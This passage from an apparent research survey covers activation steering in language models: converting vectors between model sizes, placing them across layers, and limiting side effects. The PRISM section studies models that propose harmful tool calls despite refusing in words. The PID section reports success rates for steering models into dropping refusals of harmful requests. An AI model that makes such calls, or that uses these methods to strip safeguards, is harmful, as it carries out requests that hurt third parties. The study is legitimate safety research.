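Vitenko also computed native vectors in the 8B and 30B models, by taking the difference between mean activations before ordinary paragraphs and before doubts. These saved 26.7% and 25.9% of tokens, less than the mapped vector. This doesn't mean that conversion improves a vector, because the two kinds of vector were made with different methods, and the autoencoder method had already saved more tokens than the difference in means in the small model.

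Isolating the effect of conversion requires comparing mapped and native vectors made with the same recipe. In the 8B model, a difference in means mapped from the 1.7B model saved 22.0% of tokens on MATH, compared with 26.7% for the native one, so conversion kept about four fifths of the saving. On the competition problems, the two were almost equal, with savings of 8.7% and 8.8%. In the 30B model, the mapped difference in means did worse, because no steering strength kept the loss of accuracy within the limit. VERS shows that a mapped vector works in the 235B model, but doesn't compare it with a native one.

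The main weakness is that every model lost between 3 and 7 points on competition problems. Only the 8B model clearly lost less than the 1.7B. Conversion can't be the main cause, because the source model lost the most. The native differences in means also lowered the estimated accuracy of the 8B and 30B models, by 2.4 and 3.9 points.

A more likely cause is that the vector suppresses useful checks along with useless ones. In 1,000 unsteered solutions by the small model, 41% of the doubts left a correct answer unchanged, and only 1.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Hard problems may depend more on doubts that correct errors. Vitenko built a vector only from doubts that had changed nothing, but it was almost identical to the vector built from all doubts and reduced accuracy by about as much. The losses fit this explanation, but Vitenko notes that the tests don't rule out other effects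 of steering.

### PRISM: unsafe tool calls in models of up to 70 billion parameters

PRISM applies conversion to a safety problem. A model that can use software tools may refuse a harmful request in words and still propose the tool call that would carry it out. One test request asks a recruitment assistant to exclude job candidates who went to public schools or live in poor neighbourhoods. A response counts as unsafe if it contains a valid tool call that advances the harmful request, regardless of the accompanying text.

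Bonás and colleagues built the vectors in models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. They sampled four responses to each request and weighted the request's activation by how often its responses were unsafe compared with the average, a graded version of the difference in means. They fitted the maps on 1,024 harmless inputs. The final test used 40 scenarios in five languages, with four responses to each version, for a total of 800 responses per condition.

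Subtracting the mapped vector reduced the rate of unsafe calls by 7.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 13) in Ministral 3 14B, from a baseline of 18.6%, and by 35.15 points (23 to 47) in Llama 3.1 70B, from a baseline of 48.4%. In the third pair, Qwen3.5 9B and 27B, neither model proposed a relevant call in the 340 responses used for tuning, so the researchers couldn't set the vector's strength or test for a reduction.

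On 914 harmless tasks that required a tool, steering lowered accuracy by only 0.77 points in Ministral 3 14B and didn't change it in Llama 3.1 70B. All the tasks were in English, so they don't show whether steering reduces accuracy in the other four languages.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on which language model labels the responses, and no human checked the labels. The main figures use labels from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 label every response from Llama 3.1 70B that contained a candidate call. The two models' labels differed for 59% of these 952 responses.

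| Judge | Unsafe without steering | Unsafe with steering | Reduction in points | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 48.4% | 13.0% | 35.2 | 73% |
| Claude | 53.6% | 15.0% | 38.6 | 72% |
| Grok | 18.3% | 5.9% | 12.4 | 68% |

Grok used a much stricter definition of an unsafe call, but steering removed about the same proportion of unsafe calls according to all three judges. That proportion is the more reliable result, although the judges could share errors.

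It is less clear what the vector represents. Random vectors of the same length changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.63 points in the larger models, but in Llama 3.1 70B a vector built from shuffled labels reduced the rate by 17.55 points, half as much as the mapped vector. A vector built from how often the model called any tool, harmful or not, reduced it by 28.41 points. Much of the mapped vector's effect may therefore come from making the model less likely to call tools when it receives this kind of request. If so, the effect didn't extend to the harmless tasks, where accuracy stayed the same.

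The mapped vectors did not always outperform native ones. When the team tuned the strength of each separately, the mapped vector reduced unsafe calls more in both Ministral 3 14B (7.65 points against 2.76) and Llama 3.1 70B (35.15 against 29.92). The Ministral result reflects the tuning, which had selected a native strength only a quarter of the mapped one. At equal strength, the native vector reduced unsafe calls by 10.54 points, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless tasks by 3.39 points. When the team steered in the opposite direction to try to increase unsafe calls, the native vector had the larger effect in two of the three models.

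### What the large model still has to provide

Fitting a map on text requires the large model's activations, usually for thousands of inputs. Lee and colleagues need only the large model's output vectors to fit their map, but any steering requires access to the activations while the model runs, so none of these methods can steer a model available only through a chat window or a text-based API.

The strength also has to be found again for the large model, because the length of a mapped vector doesn't reliably indicate the right strength. Vitenko rescales the vector after mapping it and then tests several strengths on the large model, as do Bonás and colleagues. In VERS, the best value of c fell from 1.0 in the 1.7B model to 0.75 in the next two and rose to 1.5 in the largest. At c = 2, the largest model hit its length limit in 39% of attempts on the competition problems. Lee and colleagues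 multiplied their vectors by 20 in three sizes of GPT-2 but by only 4 in the largest. These figures suggest no formula for predicting the right strength from the size of the model.

Besides activations and a new strength, PRISM needed each large model's own responses to harmful requests, labelled as safe or unsafe. Bonás and colleagues trained probes on these responses to choose the layer. The native vector uses the same kind of data, so the conversion saved little work in that experiment.

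Conversion is more useful when the vector is hard to make or when the large model provides too few examples to build one. VERS is hard to make because its recipe required training a natural language autoencoder, which Vitenko did only for the 1.7B model. Examples could be scarce in well-behaved models. Qwen3.5 27B, for instance, made unsafe calls in only 1% of its unsteered responses under the neutral instructions. A smaller model that misbehaves more often could supply the examples, provided that the behaviour has the same internal basis in both models. For an ordinary trait with plenty of examples, a researcher with access to the large model can compute a difference in means there directly and avoid the errors that conversion introduces.

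## How should an intervention be placed and divided across layers?

Steering at several layers usually works better than steering at one, as long as the researcher divides the strength among the layers or trains all the vectors together. Adding a full-strength vector at every layer can reduce a model's accuracy to chance. The direct comparisons only cover models with up to 9 billion parameters. No single layer suits every behaviour, so researchers have to search for the right layer again when they move to a larger model.

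### Choosing one layer

Researchers usually give the best layer as a fraction of the model's depth, because the same layer number falls at different relative depths in a 32-layer model and an 80-layer one. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to ranges of layers, steering four neighbouring layers at a time in models with 28 and 36 layers and eight in a model with 64, so that each range covers a similar share of the depth.

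Even the best layer's fractional depth in a small model is only a starting point for finding the best layer in a larger one. For personality traits, the best layer was almost halfway up Llama 3 8B but little more than a third of the way up the 70B model. The best depth varies more between behaviours, from about 40% of the way up for refusal to 80% for concepts such as Paris.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* offers a way to forecast the best layer without trying them all. The method takes the step that turns a model's final activation into token scores and applies it to the activation at an earlier layer, a technique known as the logit lens:

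A(l) = share of prompts for which Output(Norm(h(l))) ranks the right next token first

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, A was zero up to layer 15 for all five groups of prompts tested, including sums and capital cities. It rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with A at zero for the first 70 to 80% of their depth.

Steering worked best where A was high. Across the layers of those four models, the rank correlation between A and the effect of steering was between 0.66 and 0.93, depending on the model and the group of prompts. Part of this correlation arises because both quantities rise with depth. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation over all five groups of prompts was 0.78, and it fell to 0.51 after controlling for depth.

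Choosing the layer with the highest A works only slightly better than always steering late. In Gemma 2 2B, the layer with the highest A gave at least 99.6% of the best possible effect in every group when the search excluded the final layer. Always using the second-to-last layer gave between 79% and 100%. Both rules did far better than the common practice of steering at the middle layer. In the paper's test of steering Gemma 2 2B to write about Paris instead of London, steering at layer 13 changed nothing, while steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris".

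A measures how well a concept lines up with the output vectors of particular words, and scoring particular words favours late layers, as it did in the audit of 17 models. Refusal doesn't depend on one particular word, and removing the refusal direction already worked at layer 8 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B.

Steering can fail at a layer even when the concept can be read from it. In Gemma 2 2B, a trained classifier identified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including the first, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

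The same measure, A, can also predict which concepts will respond to steering at all. Across about two dozen contrasts, such as Europe versus Asia, the highest A at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. Many concepts had almost no A and almost no effect, which inflates these correlations. Among concepts with A above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but stayed above 0.8 in the other three models.

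The forecast also works across models, as the value of A in Qwen2.5 1.5B predicted the steering effect in Llama 3.1 8B with a correlation of 0.85. A researcher could therefore use a small model to rule out unpromising concepts before using computing time on a large one.

The Pythia results are weaker evidence about size than they first appear. The number of concepts the paper counts as steerable rose with model size, but this count includes every concept with A above 10%, whether or not it responded to steering. Steering itself raised the target word's probability about as much in the second-smallest model as in the largest. The average rise across concepts was 1.1 percentage points at 160 million parameters, 3.8 at 410 million, 2.2 at 1 billion, 3.0 at 2.8 billion and 3.7 at 6.9 billion.

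### Adding a vector at several layers

If a researcher adds αv at k layers, the residual stream keeps every copy. The final activation is

h' = h + kαv + R

where R stands for the changes in what later layers write. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the effect of a single vector in the same way, into a part that persists to the output and a remainder. In a 32-layer model, adding v at every layer leaves 32v in the stream. Keeping the total at v means adding v/32 each time.

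Researchers usually estimate a different vector for each layer, so the total is the sum of those vectors. The sum of 32 vectors of length 1 has length 32 if they all point the same way, and √32, or about 5.7, if they are all perpendicular to each other. Vectors for one behaviour probably fall somewhere in between, so the right divisor depends on how similar their directions are.

Dividing the steering strength across layers also changes the input to the layers in between. Adding a vector of size 3 at the first of three layers shifts the residual stream by 3 from that layer on, while adding the same vector at size 1 at each layer shifts it by 1, then 2, then 3. The total shift after the last layer is the same, but the earlier layers work on a less disturbed activation.

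Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, tested steering without dividing its strength across layers. They built difference-in-means vectors from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences and added them at strength 1 at the middle layer or at every layer. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

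| Model | Toxic: unsteered | Toxic: middle layer | Toxic: all layers | MMLU: unsteered | MMLU: middle layer | MMLU: all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 61.0 | 60.5 | 37.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.0 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 4.3 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 48.3 | 44.8 | 23.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 3.9 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 74.3 | 73.5 | 48.6 |

Steering at all layers reduced two of these models to about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. The fall in toxicity is therefore little evidence that the steering worked, since random text isn't toxic. Steering only the middle layer at the same strength had almost no effect. The same coefficient can thus be too weak at one layer and far too strong when applied at every layer.

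A fairer test fixes the total steering strength and varies only how it is divided across layers. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) ran this test in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and found that the division matters too. A bell-shaped allocation, largest at one depth and tapering off on both sides, made the models more honest than random shares or equal shares at every layer. It also beat equal shares confined to a band around the best single layer.

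*CircuitSteer* (2026) takes its steering vectors from a circuit of sparse-autoencoder features. At each layer, it averages the directions of the circuit's features, multiplies the average by a coefficient that is the same for the whole model, and adds the result to the residual stream. Averaging keeps the addition from growing with the number of features in a layer, but the total added still grows with the number of layers. *CircuitSteer* argues that repeated additions prevent later layers from undoing the change. However, in most of the language models where researchers have tracked a steered activation, later layers enlarged the change, so this may not be why the method works.

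### Counting the same shift more than once

Vectors estimated in an unsteered model also overlap, and dividing the strength doesn't solve this. Suppose each layer widens the gap between toxic and non-toxic text by 1 along some direction, so the gap is 1 after the first layer, 2 after the second and 3 after the third. Closing it takes a total push of 3, but adding the difference in means at all three layers gives a push of 6. Over 32 such layers, the total push would be 528 instead of 32.

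Estimating the vectors in sequence solves this. The researcher adds the first vector, runs the toxic examples through the model again, and measures the gap that remains at the second layer. In the example, this gap is 1 because the first vector's effect carries forward. The third layer's remaining gap is also 1, so the total is 3.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) draw a similar distinction for models that follow a written instruction. The accumulated effect at a layer is everything the instruction has changed up to that point, and the local effect is what that layer contributes. A vector for a single layer has to reproduce the accumulated effect, whereas a set of vectors for all layers should reproduce the local effects.

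Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, compared the two ways of estimating vectors. Re-estimating each layer's difference in means after steering the earlier layers lowered the share of toxic continuations from 1.12% to 0.68% in Gemma 2 2B, and from 1.78% to 1.21% in Llama 3 8B. MMLU scores barely changed. Re-estimation lowered the toxic share less, or not at all, for maps that also rescale the activations. The overlapping vectors had steered too weakly, although by the arithmetic they should have steered too strongly, so re-estimation may help mainly by producing vectors that fit the activations they are added to.

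### From selected heads to transport maps

An early method of steering in many places was inference-time intervention, which Li, Patel and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful. It edits the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the whole stream. For each head, a linear classifier learns to separate two sets of examples, and the direction that best separates them becomes the steering vector β:

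a' = a + λβ

Here a is the head's output and λ is the strength. The stream sums the heads' outputs, so these edits also accumulate. The method estimates every vector in the unsteered model.

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, compared inference-time intervention with their own method, activation transport, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The best intervention strength λ for inference-time intervention was 8 for reducing toxicity in Gemma 2 2B and 3 in Llama 3 8B. For truthfulness it was 2 in both models, so the strength had to be tuned for each task.

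Activation transport replaces the fixed push with a small map for each coordinate:

T(a) = ωa + β

To fit the map, the researchers sort the coordinate's values on the source examples and on the target examples, pair them in order from smallest to largest, and fit a straight line through the pairs. For example, if the source values are 1, 2 and 3 and the target values are 4, 6 and 8, the line is T(a) = 2a + 2, which reproduces the target values exactly. A difference in means would add 4 to each source value and give 5, 6 and 7, which have the right average but too little spread.

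They fit the maps one layer at a time, applying the earlier maps before fitting the next. The user then sets a strength λ between 0 and 1:

a' = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

At λ = 1, the map moves the source values fully to its estimate of the target values. This setting worked best for toxicity, truthfulness and adding a concept, so much of the tuning is unnecessary. In Llama 3 8B, it reduced toxic continuations from 5.8% to 1.35% and lowered the MMLU score by 0.8 points. Fixing ω at 1, which turns the map into a difference in means, reduced toxic continuations to 1.38%, so most of the benefit in that test came from the sequence of shifts rather than from rescaling.

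### Training all the layers together

Fitting in sequence lets each map take account of the earlier ones, but an early map still can't adjust to its effect on later layers. LinEAS, the method that Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains all the maps at once. It places a map T after each chosen layer f, so that the model computes

output = f(L+1) ∘ T(L) ∘ f(L) ∘ … ∘ T(1) ∘ f(1)

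where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. At every layer, the training measures how far the steered source activations are from the target activations, using the same sorting and pairing as before. It adds these distances together and adjusts all the maps to reduce the sum. If the first map improves its own layer but pushes the tenth out of place, the sum records both effects.

With 32 sentences of each kind, LinEAS reduced toxic continuations in Gemma 2 2B from 4.0% to 0.73%, compared with 1.6% for the sequential maps. The advantage was small or absent in the two largest models tested. In Qwen 7B, LinEAS reduced the rate to 1.88%, compared with 2.25% for the sequential maps, and in DeepSeek 7B the sequential maps did slightly better. LinEAS took 564 seconds to train, compared with 16 for the sequential method, which is still little compute at this size.

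Joint training can also determine which layers to edit. Adding a penalty for every coordinate that a map changes made the training leave most coordinates unchanged. In Qwen 7B, editing about 1% of the coordinates reduced toxicity as much as editing all of them, with slightly better MMLU scores. A further penalty on whole layers concentrated the edits in a few layers, and in Gemma 2 2B these layers were much the same for five unrelated concepts.

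A follow-up, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), also learns how strongly to steer each input at each layer. Training with the LinEAS objective alone produced a strength close to 1 for every input, because that objective did not reward leaving harmless text unchanged. The paper therefore adds a penalty for changing activations that need no correction.

### Feedback control across layers

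Nguyen and colleagues borrow their method from engineering. A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) keeps a machine at a set point, such as a temperature, by responding to the current error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in the error. In PID steering, the error r(k) is the gap between the target and source averages at layer k, and the vector to add is

u(k) = Kp·r(k) + Ki·[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + Kd·[r(k) − r(k−1)]

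The constants Kp, Ki and Kd weight the proportional, integral and derivative terms. If only Kp is nonzero, the method is an ordinary difference in means at every layer.

The argument for the second part, the integral, is that proportional steering alone never fully closes a gap that later layers keep reopening. Suppose each layer adds 1 to the gap and steering then removes half of it. The gap before steering goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2. The integral part keeps growing as long as any gap remains, so it eventually adds enough steering to close the gap. It can also overshoot, because the sum of past gaps is still there when the current gap reaches zero. The derivative part reduces the overshoot.

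The proof assumes a limit on how strongly each layer amplifies a change, and the correction needs enough layers to settle. One of the paper's two demonstrations used an untrained network with 150 layers, about twice as many as Llama 3 70B.

In Llama 3 8B, PID steering reduced toxic continuations to 0.72%, compared with 1.21% for sequential differences in means. The standard deviations across runs were 0.4 to 0.5 points, so the improvement is uncertain. When the aim was to stop models from refusing harmful requests, PID steering raised the success rate from 93.3% with a difference in means to 94.9% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 74.0% to 79.8% in Gemma 2 27B, the largest language model tested. These gains are modest for a method with three constants to tune, and one larger gain at 27 billion parameters doesn't establish a trend with size.

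PID steering uses feedback only to build its vectors. The gaps are averages over training examples, and the vectors stay fixed when the model answers a new question, regardless of its activations. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the same three-part formula to models that control robots, but corrects over time instead of over layers. It measures the error at each time step as the robot moves and adjusts the intervention's strength for the next step.

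### Vectors written by a second network

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, train a second network to produce steering vectors on request. The network reads an instruction, such as a request to answer in C++ syntax, and in the best version also reads the main model's activations on the user's prompt. A small MLP turns the second network's final activation g into the vector:

h' = h + MLP(g)

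The training data contain about 16,000 instructions with example answers. The researchers keep the main model fixed and train the second network so that the steered model predicts those answers.

On instructions its network had never seen, HyperSteer scored 0.61 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.93 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.76 and 1.09 for putting the instruction in the prompt. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines following the instruction, answering the question and fluency. A version that read the instruction and the user's prompt, but not the main model's activations, scored 0.48 and 0.76. One that read only the instruction scored 0.37 and 0.63. On instructions from its training data, the full HyperSteer slightly outperformed prompting in both models.

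HyperSteer removes the need to build each vector separately, but it doesn't show how to place or divide an intervention across layers, because it steers only at layer 20 in both models. It may also take a lot of compute to apply to larger models. The network that generates the vectors starts as a copy of the main model with some of the later layers removed, so using the same design for a 70-billion-parameter model would require training a network with tens of billions of parameters.

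### One layer or many at equal coherence

Heyman and Vandeputte made the fairest comparison of steering one layer with steering many. They trained vectors to reproduce the changes that a written instruction causes in a model's activations, either for one layer or for all layers together. They adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as those the written instruction produced. The table shows how strongly the answers displayed the intended trait, from 0 to 100, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

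| Model | One layer | All layers | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.4 | 95.8 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 91.3 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.8 | 83.6 | 71.6 |

All-layer steering had a smaller advantage when the coherence requirement was looser. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering one layer then scored 89.0 and steering all layers scored 98.9. The experiment tested an ordinary difference in means at only one layer, where it scored 28.9 to 34.8 under the stricter requirement, so it doesn't show whether that method would benefit as much from being spread across layers.

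They also steered two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts and scored the answers on the same 0-to-2 scale that Sun and colleagues used. Steering at all layers instead of one raised the score from 0.31 to 0.78 in the 2B model, but only from 0.90 to 1.05 in the 9B model. Larger models may have less need for steering to be spread across layers. The difference could also arise because the single-layer tests used layer 20 in both models, which is proportionally much deeper in the 2B model.

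Steering more layers doesn't help every model. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz et al., 2026) trains adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that produce a behaviour. It then calculates how each layer's activations begin to shift as the adapter's strength rises from zero, and uses the average shift as that layer's steering vector. With the best version of the method, steering all layers instead of one raised the share of answers with the intended style from 64.7% to 81.2% in Qwen2.5-VL 3B and from 32.0% to 34.3% in Gemma 4 E2B. In Mistral 7B, it lowered the share from 42.5% to 35.4%, mainly because the model almost stopped producing analogies.

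Kunda and colleagues looked for an explanation in how evenly the push was spread. Their effective layer count is

P = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … )

where each p is one layer's share of the total squared length of the vectors. Two layers with equal shares give P = 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.2. The average count was 7.4 in Qwen, 11.1 in Mistral and 20.3 in Gemma. The model that gained most thus had the most concentrated push, but Mistral did worse than Gemma despite its lower count, so the count alone doesn't predict the benefit.

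None of these studies compares steering at one layer with steering at many in a model above 9 billion parameters. Ali and colleagues and Hao and colleagues steered 70-billion-parameter models one layer at a time, while Deshpande and colleagues steered OLMo-2 32B at every layer. Comparing the two methods without tuning the steering strength would be even more misleading in models this large, because adding one vector at all 80 layers of Llama 3 70B puts 80 copies in the residual stream, compared with 32 in the 8B model.

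## How can an intervention avoid damaging the model's other abilities?

An intervention does the least harm when it acts only on the inputs that need it and changes only the necessary part of the activation. Several methods aim to do one or both. Most of the evidence on how much they damage other abilities comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a loss that looks negligible on one test can be several times larger on another. Writing an instruction in the prompt is a simple alternative to steering.

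### Measuring the damage

Researchers most often look for damage with a general benchmark such as MMLU. Multiple-choice questions are a lenient test, because the steered model only has to rank one letter above the others at a single token. In a long answer, steering can affect every token, and the model builds on what it has already written. If a model gets each step of a calculation right 99% of the time without steering and 98% with it, and one mistake spoils the answer, steering lowers accuracy by one percentage point on a one-step question but from 61% to 36% on a 50-step problem. Real models sometimes catch their mistakes, so the loss may be smaller. Still, VERS, the method for shortening reasoning, reduced Qwen3 235B's accuracy far more on competition problems than on MATH.

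Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If steering cuts the probability of every correct token by 5%, perplexity rises by about 5%. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, and most of them are easy to predict, it barely changes when steering worsens the predictions of a few important ones, such as the digits in a sum. It can also mislead when researchers compute it on the steered model's own output, because a model that repeats one word endlessly produces very predictable text and so gets a low perplexity.

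Tests of open-ended answers catch failures like that, usually by having another language model score them. SteerEval, the benchmark that *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* introduced, has GPT-4.1 mini give each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for showing the intended concept (C), following the user's instruction (I) and fluency (F). It combines them as a harmonic mean:

combined score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

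An answer that scores 4, 1 and 4 gets 2, although its ordinary average is 3.

Small losses are hard to detect with any of these tests. A score of 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, although comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same questions reduces the noise. This noise may partly explain why so few of the settings Raj chose under a one-point limit on capability loss passed again on new questions.

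### Does steering beat a written instruction?

SteerEval has 72 targets covering personality, sentiment and features of language, set at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the broad target is an enthusiastic answer, the middle one is celebratory emphasis and the finest is the word "hooray". The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tuned the strength of each vector on separate examples. RePS trains a steering vector on pairs of matching and non-matching answers. The table gives the combined score, averaged over the three models and the three kinds of target.

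| Method | Broad | Middle | Finest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Written instruction | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference in means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

On broad targets, steering vectors do about as well as a plain instruction. They sometimes express the trait more strongly, but lower output quality offsets that advantage. For broad personality targets in Gemma 2 9B, the difference-in-means vector scored 3.16 on the concept alone and the instruction scored 2.57, but their combined scores for concept and quality were 3.10 and 2.99.

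Steering with the difference in means had almost no effect on the most fine-grained targets. Increasing the strength often didn't help, even when it damaged the rest of the answer. This is probably because the target requires a particular string at one suitable point in the answer, while steering adds the same vector at every token.

Hewitt argues that vectors trained by gradient descent preserve quality better than difference-in-means vectors. In these averages, though, the trained vector is clearly better only at the finest level.

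On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that compares steering methods, instructions in the prompt often work better than steering vectors. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* attributes this partly to AxBench's targets. They come from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, which are often very specific, and vectors do worst on specific targets.

Later steering methods have narrowed the gap with prompting. HyperSteer slightly outscored prompting on instructions from its training data, and Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer vectors beat a written instruction in two of three models. Their lead was widest in Qwen2.5 7B, which followed the instruction least well, so vectors may be most useful where prompting works poorly. But *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that, in two models, vectors that beat a prompt also tended to have larger side effects.

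### Rotating the activation at constant length

Adding a vector usually changes the length of the activation, and normalisation then rescales everything else in it. Rotation avoids this. The researcher chooses two perpendicular directions of length 1, b₁ for the behaviour and b₂ to complete a plane, and turns only the part of the activation that lies in that plane:

h' = h − p + |p|(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

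Here p is the part of h in the plane and θ is the chosen angle. At θ = 0°, that part points directly towards the behaviour, and at θ = 180° it points directly away from it.

In the toy example of refusal, the activation was (0, 6, 8) and the steering vector was (3, −4, 0). The vectors b₁ = (0.6, −0.8, 0) and b₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) span the plane of rotation. The part of the activation in this plane is (0, 6, 0), with length 6, and setting θ = 0 turns the activation into (3.6, −4.8, 8). The first entry now exceeds the second, so the model refuses. The total length is still 10, so the third entry is still 0.80 after normalisation. Adding the steering vector raised it to 0.91, so the addition affects a component that depends only on the third entry, while the rotation does not.

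Rotation also moves an activation to a set direction in the plane instead of by a set distance, so it can't push an activation that already shows the behaviour far beyond its usual range. But rotation limits the strength of the intervention, because the change can never be longer than 2|p|, where p is the part of the activation in the plane. If p is a tenth as long as the whole activation, the relative strength can't exceed 0.2.

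A change that keeps an activation's length constant can still do harm. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's rotations, the directions for wealth and gender disturbed later activations more than random directions did. Rotation prevents the damage caused by rescaling, but it can still alter information that other behaviours depend on.

### Steering only when a condition holds

Conditional steering leaves most inputs untouched. It compares the activation with a second vector s, which detects the situation that calls for steering:

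h' = h + αv if s·h > τ, otherwise h' = h

The threshold τ sets how easily the condition triggers steering. On ordinary inputs, the average performance loss is roughly the loss caused by steering multiplied by the share of those inputs that trigger it by mistake. For example, steering Gemma 2 2B at every layer lowered its MMLU score by 26 points. If a condition had applied the same steering to only 2% of the questions, and those questions were no more sensitive to steering than the rest, the average loss would have been about half a point. Raising τ reduces these false alarms, but the model then goes unsteered more often when steering is needed.

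The condition requires a detector, usually a classifier trained on labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether a model's own neurons could serve as the detector without labels. They chose neurons by the texts that activate them and by what they add to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

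Limiting steering to certain inputs can't protect an ability that the model needs on those same inputs. VERS acts only at paragraph breaks, but the model also begins useful checks there, which may explain the method's losses on hard problems.

### Projecting away ordinary inputs

Null-space methods replace the on-off switch with a strength that varies with the activation and is zero for ordinary inputs. With a single steering vector, the equation is

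h' = h + α(g·h)v

where g is perpendicular to the activations that ordinary inputs produce. To find g, the researcher starts with a vector s that responds to the target inputs and removes every part of it that ordinary activations share.

Suppose ordinary activations all lie in the plane spanned by (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so their first two entries are always equal. An ordinary request produces (3, 3, 5), a harmful request produces (5, 1, 2), and the detector is s = (2, 0, 1). The ordinary request's dot product with s is 2·3 + 0·3 + 1·5 = 11, and the harmful request's is 2·5 + 0·1 + 1·2 = 12, so the intervention would steer both almost equally.

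The projection removes the part of s along each direction of the plane:

- along (1, 1, 0), the dot product with s is 2 and the squared length is 2, so the part is (1, 1, 0)
- along (0, 0, 1), the dot product is 1 and the squared length is 1, so the part is (0, 0, 1)

That leaves g = (2, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1) = (1, −1, 0). Its dot product is 3 − 3 = 0 with the ordinary request and 5 − 1 = 4 with the harmful one. With α = 0.25, the intervention adds one copy of v to the harmful request and nothing to the ordinary one.

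Real activations don't lie exactly in a plane. The researcher has to protect the directions along which ordinary activations vary most and ignore the rest, so ordinary requests still receive some of the push. For example, an ordinary request at (3.4, 2.6, 5) would receive 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 copies of v. Protecting more directions reduces this unwanted push but also removes more of the detector.

For the same number of protected directions, projecting them out of a detector removes less of it in a wider model. With 500 protected directions, a random detector keeps about 59% of its length in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and 97% in Llama 3 70B, which has 8,192. The advantage shrinks if ordinary activations use more directions in the larger model, and projection can't help if the detector responds only to features that ordinary inputs also have.

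### Staying near the usual activations

Manifold methods start from a different worry, which is that later layers respond unpredictably to activations outside the region they normally receive. The simplest version keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along the main directions of ordinary variation:

v' = QQᵀv

where the columns of Q are those directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. If (2, 0, 1) had been the steering vector in the example above, this projection would have kept (1, 1, 1) and thrown away (1, −1, 0), the very part that the null-space projection kept for the detector.

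The two projections don't conflict as long as they apply to different vectors. The null-space projection suits the detector, which should ignore what ordinary inputs have in common. The steering vector should resemble the model's ordinary activations, and using the null-space part for it would push the activation out of the plane where those lie.

PRISM gives some evidence from a large model. A vector converted from another model made Llama 3.1 70B safer without lowering its accuracy on harmless tool tasks, though this is a narrow test of capability. Bonás and colleagues limited the vectors to 256 main directions to convert them between models, not to protect other abilities.

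A flat projection can't follow a curve like those Wurgaft and colleagues fitted for weekdays and ages. Their method requires activations for a series of ordered values, so it is hard to see how to apply it to refusal or honesty.

### Changing only a few coordinates

A steering vector normally changes thousands of coordinates at once, and many of them may have nothing to do with the target. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, propose a method called AUSteer that changes at most 100. They start from the way a weight matrix W acts on an activation x:

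Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

Each w is a column of the matrix. Changing one coordinate of x therefore changes how much of one fixed vector reaches the output.

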